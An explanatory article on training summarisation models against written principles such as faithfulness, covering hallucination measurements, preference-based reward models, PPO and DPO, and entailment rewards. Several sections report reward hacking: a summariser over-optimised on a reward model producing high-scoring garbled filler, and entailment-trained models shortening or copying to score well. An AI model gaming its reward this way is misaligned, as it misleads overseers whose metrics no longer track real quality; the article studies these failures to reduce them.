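# Training summarisers against written principles to reduce hallucination

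## What summarisers get wrong, and how a written principle becomes a training signal

Automatic summarisation produces a shorter version of a document that keeps its main information. Extractive systems select sentences from the source. Abstractive systems, which include large language models, write new sentences, and these can contain information that is not in the source. A typical faulty summary reads well and stays on topic but gives a name, date or reason that the document does not support. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination, or an unsupported claim, and call a summary faithful when the source supports everything in it.

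One remedy starts with a written principle, a standard in ordinary language that can be as short as "state only what the source supports" or "be concise". People or a language model judge summaries by that standard, and developers train the summariser on the judgments. This work began in 2019 with human raters and written guidelines, and has since moved towards using language models and automatic fact-checkers as judges.

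An invented news item shows what a judge has to decide.

> Source: The council voted 6–3 on Tuesday to close the Mill Road library in March. A petition with 1,200 signatures opposed it. Staff will be offered posts at the central library.
>
> Summary A: The council voted 6–3 to close the Mill Road library in March.
>
> Summary B: The council voted to close the Mill Road library to save money, despite a 1,200-signature petition, and staff will be offered posts at the central library.

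Summary A makes three atomic claims, or statements that can be checked separately: the council voted to close the library, the margin was 6–3, and the closure comes in March. The source supports all three. Summary B makes four, and one of them, the wish to save money, is unsupported because the source gives no reason for the closure. But B tells the reader more. Suppose an editor wants a good summary to include four key facts: the closure vote, the March date, the petition and the staff offers.

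| | Atomic claims with support in the source | Key facts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Summary B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

A judge prefers summary A when applying "be faithful" and summary B when applying "be complete". Work from 2024 onwards scores faithfulness, completeness and concision separately.

### How often summaries contain unsupported claims

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people search summaries for such claims word by word. They drew 500 articles at random from the test portion of XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary that a journalist wrote to introduce it. For each article, they took the journalist's summary and one from each of four neural systems. PtGen was a recurrent network that could copy words from the source, TConvS2S was a convolutional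 network, TranS2S was a Transformer with random starting weights, and BertS2S was a similar Transformer that started from BERT, Google's pretrained language model. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article–summary pairs. They were told to ignore the summary's general quality, mark every span that the article did not support, and label each span as intrinsic or extrinsic.

An intrinsic error misrepresents material that is in the document. An extrinsic error adds material that a reader could not infer from the document. Paraphrases and sound inferences count as neither. One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. TranS2S produced the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", an intrinsic error, since the article mentions Khan and the office but does not say he held it. PtGen gave Goldsmith's first name as Nigel, an extrinsic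 error, since that name appears nowhere in the article. In the library example, the motive in Summary B is extrinsic. A summary saying that the council closed the central library would contain an intrinsic error.

| Summaries by | Intrinsic error (%) | Extrinsic error (%) | Either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
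| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

The count is conservative because it includes a summary only if all three annotators put the same label on at least one of its words. Their word-level agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) between 0.67 and 0.73.

The journalists' row helps explain the systems' extrinsic rates. As far as anyone supposed, the BBC's writers had not invented anything, but an opening sentence often includes a full name or a year that the body of the article does not repeat. A system that learned to write exactly like them would put unsupported material into about three quarters of its summaries, which is roughly what the four systems did. Much of the extrinsic rate therefore comes from XSum. The intrinsic rate was more than twice the journalists' figure for every system, and Maynez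 and colleagues attributed it to weak understanding of the document. All four systems are now far out of date, so the percentages no longer apply, but the effect of the references does.

### Why imitation produces invention

Standard supervised training shows the model a document $x$ and a reference summary $y$ and adjusts the model to make the reference more probable. The quantity it minimises is the log loss,

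$$\text{loss}(x,y) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_t$ is the word at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the words before it, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that word. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the document supports the word. As Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, observe, the objective does not distinguish a made-up fact from an unimportant choice between synonyms. If Summary B were the reference for the library story, the model could lower its loss only by giving more probability to "to save money" after a source that contains no motive. The general lesson available to it is that stories about closures tend to have a sentence about money.

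Log loss also has no upper limit. A model that gives zero probability to a single reference has an infinite loss, so it must give some probability to every reference in the data, including the bad ones. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, checked 300 headlines by hand from Gigaword, a collection of news headlines paired with their text, and found that 35% required facts absent from the text. One dated a Microsoft release to Thursday although the text gave no day, and a model that learns to predict "Thursday" there will invent dates elsewhere. The headlines that required absent facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for those that followed from the text. Kang and Hashimoto therefore proposed dropping the examples with the highest loss during training.

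That filter helps less than the averages suggest. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) tested it on BART, a pretrained summariser, with five datasets. In one dataset, a set of Cochrane medical reviews, some reference summaries contained the phrase "The evidence is current to" followed by a date that was not in the input. After training, the model reproduced the phrase with wrong dates. Dropping high-loss examples reduced the share of outputs with an unsupported name, number, date or medical term from 69.3% to 42.7% on the Cochrane data, but only from 76.9% to 72.6% on XSum. The losses of sound and unsound references overlapped too much for a cutoff to separate them.

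An experiment that changed little besides the references gives better evidence that they are a cause. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two senior medical students compare 100 doctor-written patient summaries with the section of the hospital record used as the source. The students found 286 unsupported or contradicted facts. Most were probably not medical mistakes, since a doctor may draw on other parts of the record or on something that changed just before discharge. The researchers then removed or replaced those facts by hand and fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 model, once on the original 100 summaries and once on the corrected ones. Unsupported claims fell from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary, while the number of missing key facts barely changed (3.77 and 3.73). The test covered only 20 patients,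 and results varied widely between summaries. GPT-4, given no examples, made 0.45 unsupported claims per summary, fewer than either version of Llama.

The same thing happens to newer models. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same kind of hospital record. Clinicians counted 29 hallucinations in the model's summaries when it was given a plain prompt, and 57 after supervised fine-tuning on clinician-written references, although its fluency rating rose from 4.05 to 4.53 out of 5. Unsupported statements, which are extrinsic errors, rose from 21 to 50, while contradictions of the source, which are roughly equivalent to intrinsic errors, went from 8 to 7. This is what one would expect if the model had learned from its references that a summary contains things the source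 does not.

Clean references would not remove the problem entirely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a well-trained language model should still generate some errors even if its training text has none, because producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, they expect the rate of false statements to be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. A summariser is given its facts in the source, so this result applies mainly when the model adds background from memory. Their argument about grading applies more directly to summaries. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing maximises the expected score. Likewise, a judge who counts key facts and deducts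 nothing for unsupported claims gives B three points and A two.

### Support in the source and truth in the world

If the council did want to save money, Summary B would be true but still unfaithful. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in summaries by language models, notes that the literature uses "hallucination" to mean either non-factual or unfaithful. It gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is correct about water but unfaithful to the passage.

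Maynez and colleagues measured that gap by asking three annotators, who could use Wikipedia and Google Search, whether each of the 1,869 machine summaries with at least one marked error was true. BertS2S did best. Of all its summaries, 73.1% were unfaithful and 7.8% were unfaithful but true, so about one in nine of its unfaithful summaries was true. For PtGen, the figures were 75.3% and 2.6%. These figures also count only cases where all three annotators agreed, so they may understate the true additions somewhat. The researchers took the lenient position that an addition is acceptable if it is factual and improves the summary.

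"State only what the source supports" is stricter, and it has a practical advantage for training because a judge can apply it with the document alone. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the view that factuality needs an external authority, whereas hallucination is a mismatch between a response and the evidence the model was supposed to use. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark, also separates factuality and hallucination.

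The definitions have since shifted. *HAD* (2025) reports that several surveys define intrinsic hallucinations as contradicting the source and extrinsic ones as impossible to verify from it, which is close to the 2020 usage. Kalai and colleagues instead define an extrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the training data or external reality. A true but unsupported motive in Summary B would be an extrinsic error under the 2020 definition but no error under theirs. The older definition is more useful for judging summaries because the judge does not need to know why the council acted.

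Even the strict principle leaves room for dispute about what "supports" means. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) uses the term "circumstantial inference" for information that a summary infers from circumstantial evidence but the source doesn't explicitly state. Many readers would guess that a council closes a library to save money, and a lenient rater might accept the phrase. A more specific principle, such as "give no reason for an event unless the source gives it", would settle the case.

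### From a principle to a preference pair

The methods differ in who judges and how, but they follow mostly the same steps. Someone writes a principle, and one or more models produce several summaries of each document. A judge uses the principle to compare the summaries with the document, then either picks the better of two or scores each one. Picking produces a preference pair, with one summary marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training then makes the summariser more likely to produce summaries like those that were chosen or scored highly.

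The judge can also be a model. Maynez and colleagues tried an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. Its scores correlated with the annotators' verdicts on faithfulness at 0.431, compared with 0.197 for ROUGE-1, a standard measure of the words that a summary shares with the reference. When they used the entailment model to pick one of the four systems' summaries for each article, 31.5% of the picks were faithful, against 26.9% for BertS2S alone, though ROUGE scores were somewhat lower. They also pointed out that such a judge can easily go wrong, because the first sentence of any document follows from the document. Summary A is its document's first sentence without "on Tuesday".

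Seethakantha and colleagues give a current example of the whole sequence. Their model writes a summary, an automatic detector flags unsupported content, and the model revises the flagged parts until the detector finds nothing more or the process reaches its limit on rounds. The two versions then form a training pair, with the revised summary as the chosen response and the first draft as the rejected one, without human labels. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on such pairs reduced hallucinations from 29 to 15 and raised relevance ratings from 3.23 to 3.90. The whole reduction was in extrinsic errors, as unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7 while contradictions stayed at 8. The team tried two detectors, a language model whose prompt followed written annotation guidelines and MedCat, which matches medical terms in the summary with those in the source. MedCat's pairs gave the best training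 result, even though Hegselmann and colleagues had found a MedCat-based detector very poor at locating the errors that experts marked. The counts are small, and a better detector might have changed the ranking.

### The training objectives

Preference pairs can train a separate reward model, whose scores then guide the summariser. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a supervised summariser by adding a final layer that outputs a single number. Its loss is

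$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the document, $y_w$ the chosen summary, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over $D$, the set of judged pairs. The reward model, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, gives summary $y$ of document $x$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two summaries' scores into the probability that the judge prefers $y_w$.

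Suppose the judge chooses summary A over summary B under the principle "be faithful", and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The difference of 1.0 corresponds to a 73% probability that the judge chooses A, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the scores of chosen summaries relative to those of rejected ones.

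Reinforcement learning then adjusts the summariser so that its own summaries receive higher scores:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

In this objective $D$ supplies only the documents. The summariser in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives summary $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training started. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have moved apart. It is the average of $\log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over summaries that the trained model writes, and it is zero when the models are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. For a single summary, the net reward is

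$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the model from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, for which the scores are somewhat reliable. They maximised $R$ with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

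Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of the objective above. For any reward $r$, the best possible summariser is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible summaries of $x$ and makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

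$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is expensive to estimate, but it is the same for both summaries of one document and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, produces the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

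At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of Summary A and halves that of B, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.626. Each step pushes the probability of the chosen summary up and that of the rejected one down, and the push is strongest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, it can also fall while both summaries become less probable, as long as B's probability falls by a larger factor.

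The wording of the principle does not appear in any of these formulas and affects training only through the labels. Changing the principle from "be faithful" to "be complete" changes $y_w$ from A to B, and the same loss then trains the summariser in the opposite direction. The label also doesn't record the judge's reason for the choice. A is shorter than B, stays closer to the source's wording and does not mention the staff, so a single pair could teach the model to prefer any of these features just as easily as it could teach that the motive was invented. To teach faithfulness specifically, the training set also needs pairs in which the faithful summary is longer or uses less of the source's wording.

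## Human raters with written guidelines, and entailment models as rewards, 2019–2023

OpenAI's early work with human raters shows how easily a summariser can learn to copy when its developers want it to be faithful. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The articles came from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which uses bullet-point highlights as reference summaries. The posts came from the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset, in which people summarised their own posts.

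Raters hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read a text with four summaries and picked the best. Their short written instructions said that a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information missing from the text or, for news, quotations that did not match it word for word. The researchers also gave Scale about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. For each dataset, the team used up to 60,000 judgments to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, with a penalty for diverging from the original GPT-2. Raters kept judging new summaries during training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times on the growing set of labels.

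The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, but it rarely copied opening greetings. When a post began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey", the summary started with the post's first three words in 0.2% of cases, compared with 28.3% over all posts. The researchers also checked 30 summaries from each model and dataset, and counted those that made only statements supported by the source.

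| Model | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised training on references | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Human feedback | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised training, then human feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The last row is the most informative. When human feedback started from the supervised model, the resulting model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, and it produced about as many accurate summaries as the supervised model. Accuracy improved greatly only where the model had also learned to copy. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into false statements.

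### Why raters rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the model's copying, neither of which faults the raters. The first is that the instructions penalised inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The second is that the original GPT-2 sometimes copied, and because its copied summaries were accurate, training reinforced copying.

It does not explain how much the raters liked copied text in general. They preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written references in 96% of Reddit comparisons and 84% of news comparisons, and they slightly preferred a baseline that repeats the first three sentences of the source to the trained model. The researchers suspected that some raters were looking for copied sentences because this is much faster than checking a paraphrase against an article. Agreement was also poor. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the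 same summary out of four 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, but researchers and hired raters agreed less than half the time.

The suspicion that raters took shortcuts in 2019 may be only partly right, because some of the reference summaries may have deserved their low ratings. Stiennon and colleagues later found that raters again preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, and examined a sample of 143 comparisons to see why. In 20 of them, raters scored the copied sentences higher by three points or more on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point of the article and ten added information that was not in it, so the raters were right to mark them down. The copied text was also about 50% longer, which helped its score for coverage.

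### Longer guidelines and closer contact with raters

Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, kept the basic method and changed how they collected the judgments. They filtered TL;DR to 123,169 posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words) and trained models in the style of GPT-3 with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They also wrote much fuller guidelines, which listed six qualities of a good summary:

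1. Essence, or whether the summary represents the post well.
2. Clarity.
3. Accuracy, or whether it contains the same information as the post.
4. Purpose, such as asking for advice when the post asks for advice.
5. Concision.
6. Style.

Raters were supposed to give more weight to the qualities higher on the list, but they had no fixed rule for trading one against another and were expected to learn this through practice and feedback. Faithfulness was one of six written principles, ranked below essence and clarity, so a rater could follow the guidelines properly and still choose a summary with an unsupported claim.

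New raters went through paid training, where for some comparisons they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough. For each real comparison, the rater read the two summaries before seeing the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss. The rater then compared the summaries and rated their confidence that one was better on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and discuss disputed cases.

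The project gathered 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries. On one subset, hired raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the gap between raters and researchers had closed. Chance agreement on a choice between two summaries is 50%, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019.

### What the reward model learned

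The researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons, using the loss given in the previous section, and tested it on pairs of summaries where the better one was known. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that an action was attributed to the wrong person, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time, so it could evidently detect at least one serious kind of intrinsic error.

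It was less reliable about length. When people had edited a summary to improve it and made it shorter, other people preferred the edited version about three quarters of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only about two thirds of the time. Another test used posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and generally do not ask for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of the reference summaries. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two times in three, and the larger model made the same mistake about a quarter of the time. Most TL;DR posts are about relationships, and many end with a request for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned that good summaries tend to end that way.

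Training then started from a supervised model and used PPO to raise the reward over a million generated summaries, with the drift penalty set at $\beta = 0.05$. Training the larger model took about 320 GPU-days.

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter human-feedback model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger human-feedback model did better still, and raters preferred its summaries in about 65% of comparisons even after an adjustment for length. The adjustment matters because the models had learned to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the larger model's lead over its supervised counterpart.

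In a separate exercise, raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. Under the written guidelines, a summary that included anything the post did not mention could score at most 5 for accuracy, and one substantial addition or contradiction meant a 4. The human-feedback models beat the supervised ones on all four scales, with the largest gain in coverage. Coherence was high for every model. The larger human-feedback model received a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for its supervised counterpart and 23% for the reference summaries. Across models, overall quality correlated closely with coverage.

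### When the reward went too far

Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of models on an earlier reward model, weakening the penalty on drift each time. Raters liked the summaries better at first. With further optimisation, the reward model's predicted quality kept rising but raters liked the summaries less, and eventually higher rewards went with worse summaries.

The worst of these models had moved to a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final models. It described a man who wanted to learn gymnastics as someone who "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The phrase "despite tried reasonable compromise offer" appeared, with small variations, in its summaries of posts about a slow landlord, a roommate who collected extra rent and an employee watching Netflix at work. The reference summaries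 of those posts mention no such offer. The researchers noted that the model's summaries still gave the rough gist of the posts, but the reward model gave high scores to plausible filler that a faithfulness principle should exclude. Drift penalties and fresh comparisons can delay the problem, but they don't remove it.

### How an overall preference lets invention through

OpenAI soon applied human feedback to instructions of every kind. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example responses and ranked model outputs. On tasks where the output should stay within a supplied text, such as summarisation and answering questions about a passage, the resulting InstructGPT models invented content in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures pool several tasks, and summarisation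 made up only 4.2% of the prompts behind the reward model's training data. InstructGPT had also learned from the contractors' example responses, so comparing it with plain GPT-3 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rankings. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, even though the InstructGPT models still invented content on these tasks.

A summary can score well overall despite making an unsupported claim. In the evaluation by Stiennon and colleagues, one Reddit post was by an 18-year-old unsure whether he and a classmate were a couple. Its human-written reference summary scored 6 overall, with 7 for coverage but 4 for accuracy, meaning that it had at least one substantial addition or contradiction. The post's title, used as a summary, scored 7 for accuracy but 2 for coverage and 2 overall. In another case, selected to illustrate the conflict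 between accuracy and coverage, a bride-to-be was anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother. Four raters chose a summary that wrongly described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, while three chose one that was entirely accurate but missed the general point of the post.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for this pattern in a larger sample. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, either written by four language models or taken from the datasets' own references. One group of crowdworkers rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5 by their own criteria. A different group marked whether each text had any of ten types of error, including inconsistency, defined as changing or misrepresenting information in the request, which roughly corresponds to unfaithfulness. The researchers then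 used regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it by much less.

A further experiment suggests that the raters failed to see some of these errors, though they may also have cared little about them. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully marked a subset of 300 examples for each error type themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did, and they missed more in the assertive texts than in the cautious ones.

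Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. The researchers acknowledge that better answers may be more confident, so this figure alone doesn't show that raters reward a confident tone. The researchers' own marks were not fully independent either. Together, though, the two results point to a bad incentive. In the library example from the previous section, a rater in a hurry may pass "to save money", which reads smoothly and confidently, but query "possibly to save money", which draws attention to the missing evidence.

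Some simple arithmetic shows what this does to training. Suppose a rater gives one point for each supported detail and takes off $w$ points for each unsupported claim that they notice, and notices a share $d$ of them. A summariser is considering a detail that has probability $p$ of being supported. Adding it raises the expected score whenever

$$p - (1-p)\,d\,w > 0, \qquad\text{that is, whenever}\qquad p > \frac{dw}{1+dw}.$$

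If the penalty equals the reward ($w = 1$) and the rater notices every unsupported claim, the detail is worth adding only if it is more likely than not to be supported. If the rater notices half of the unsupported claims, the required probability of support falls from one half to one third. If the penalty is also only a quarter of a point, it falls to one ninth. An honest rater who follows the guidelines can therefore still train a summariser to guess. Real preferences are more complicated, but any rater who values detail and misses some errors pushes the summariser towards guessing.

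Better guidelines can raise $w$, and raters with more time or better tools can raise $d$. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary, or to correct it, since two raters might agree that a problem exists even when they disagree about which summary is better overall. Researchers also soon began using language models as raters. Another option is to reward faithfulness alone instead of asking for an overall preference.

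### An entailment model as the reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) took that third approach at Google in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. Some earlier systems rewarded summaries for agreeing with a reference summary, but this also rewards repeating any unsupported claims in the reference. Roit and colleagues instead compared the summary with the source document, and needed neither references nor human preferences at this stage. They used an entailment model to apply what was in effect the principle that "everything in the summary must follow from the document".

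The entailment model was an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, Google's text-to-text model. It was trained on a general collection of entailment examples, not on summaries. Given a document and a summary, it outputs "1" for entailed or "0" for not entailed. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "1", which is close to zero when that probability is high and strongly negative when it is very low. The summariser receives this reward once, at the end of the summary.

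On its own, such a reward invites degenerate answers, because a summary that says almost nothing is easy to support. The team therefore began with a supervised summariser and penalised movement away from it. Over a whole summary, the total reward is

$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,\log p_{\mathrm{ent}}(x,y) \;-\; \alpha \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SL}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ent}}(x,y)$ is the probability that document $x$ entails summary $y$, and the supervised model, $\pi_{\mathrm{SL}}$, serves as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to entailment and less to staying close to the supervised model.

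This is the same objective as in the previous section, with $\log p_{\mathrm{ent}}$ in place of the learned reward and $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. The known solution therefore applies here too, and it takes a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{SL}}(y\mid x)\; p_{\mathrm{ent}}(x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

The ideal summariser weights each summary by its original probability times a power of its entailment probability. The power is 4 when $\alpha = 0.2$ and 9 when $\alpha = 0.1$. Suppose the supervised model finds the two library summaries equally likely, and the entailment model gives 0.95 to Summary A and 0.5 to Summary B. After ideal training, A would be about 13 times as likely as B with $\alpha = 0.2$, and over 300 times as likely with $\alpha = 0.1$. Actual training only approximates this ideal, but the example shows why a small change in $\alpha$ matters so much.

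### What the entailment reward changed

The main tests used XSum, the BBC collection whose references often contain unsupported material. The team compared two settings of the reward with ordinary supervised training and with supervised training on only the 60% of references that the entailment model accepted. The setting with $\alpha = 0.1$ also sampled words more freely than the one with $\alpha = 0.2$, so the difference between them is not due to $\alpha$ alone.

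For 100 articles, three raters read each summary and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it was comprehensible, attributable to the article, salient and concise. They had to answer "no" for even a slight deviation. The upper three rows of the table give the percentage of "yes" answers, with a margin of about five points either way. The lower rows give automatic measures on the full test set.

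| | Supervised | Filtered | Reward, α = 0.2 | Reward, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article (%) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Salient (%) | 61.6 | 61.3 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Concise (%) | 35.0 | 34.3 | 45.3 | 61.0 |
| Entailed, according to the reward model (%) | 63.9 | 74.5 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
| Summary's words also in the article (%) | 68.9 | 69.2 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Length (tokens) | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

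The stronger reward doubled the share of supported summaries. The journalists' summaries scored 23.6%, lower than any model's, which fits what Maynez and colleagues had found three years earlier. Using the same entailment model to filter the training data achieved much less than using it as a reward. Nearly all of the summaries were comprehensible.

The researchers expected a trade-off and were surprised that salience and conciseness improved as well. However, the summaries lost detail and became shorter as $\alpha$ fell, because the model learned to mention fewer things that it might get wrong. The team followed individual summaries through training with $\alpha = 0.2$ and examined 60 whose entailment verdict flipped, mostly from not entailed to entailed. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a specific detail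 with a broader one, so that two astronauts who "have landed in Florida" became two who "have returned to Earth". In 16, it had changed the main claim, and in 8, it had swapped one participant or detail for another. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

Removing the reason for an arrest improves a summary if the summariser invented the reason, but loses information if the article gave it. A yes-or-no question about salience probably misses many such losses, since the summary can still be about the right thing, whereas counting the key facts it includes would detect them.

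With the same settings, training only slightly changed the length of the 11-billion-parameter model's summaries, but it cut those of a 220-million-parameter version to half the length of the references, because shortening summaries was the easiest way to score well with the entailment model. The researchers suggested that a larger supervised model is a better anchor because it gives low probability to summaries that contain too little.

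The gap in the last column between 94.7% on the reward's own measure and 56.6% from human raters is just as important. The reward indicated that the problem was nearly solved, but raters found an unsupported statement in a large share of the summaries. Roit and colleagues examined the 39 of 100 summaries from this model that a majority of raters had rejected. Most of the errors (28) were small additions, such as names, numbers, places and job titles that were not in the article. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador when the article did not mention his job. The entailment model had accepted most of these, perhaps because it drew on facts from its own training. A summariser cannot learn to avoid errors that its reward does not detect, and later fact-checker rewards, from 2024 onwards, have the same limit.

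The team also compared their method with the human-feedback model of Stiennon and colleagues, using its published Reddit summaries. The entailment model accepted 99.4% of the summaries trained on its own reward, 94.6% of those trained on human preferences and 94.1% of those from a plain supervised T5. Q², a separate automatic score based on asking and answering questions, gave them 77.6, 74.2 and 74.3 respectively. On these measures, human feedback produced summaries no more faithful than those from supervised training of a different and larger model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the human-feedback summaries were about 40% longer than the entailment-trained ones and so had more chances to contain errors, and no people rated this set.

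### Separating faithfulness from copying

The entailment reward could in principle have led the model to copy, as happened with Ziegler and colleagues, because a copied sentence is nearly always entailed. Roit and colleagues cite Ladhak and colleagues (2022) for this danger, and they measured copying in two ways. The share of the summary's words that also occur in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0% on XSum. Density, which reflects the average length of the passages copied from the article, rose from 0.79 to 0.98. Both increases are modest, and some of the first is desirable, because removing invented names, which usually don't appear in the article, raises the share. But these measurements don't show how much of the improvement in faithfulness the extra copying could explain.

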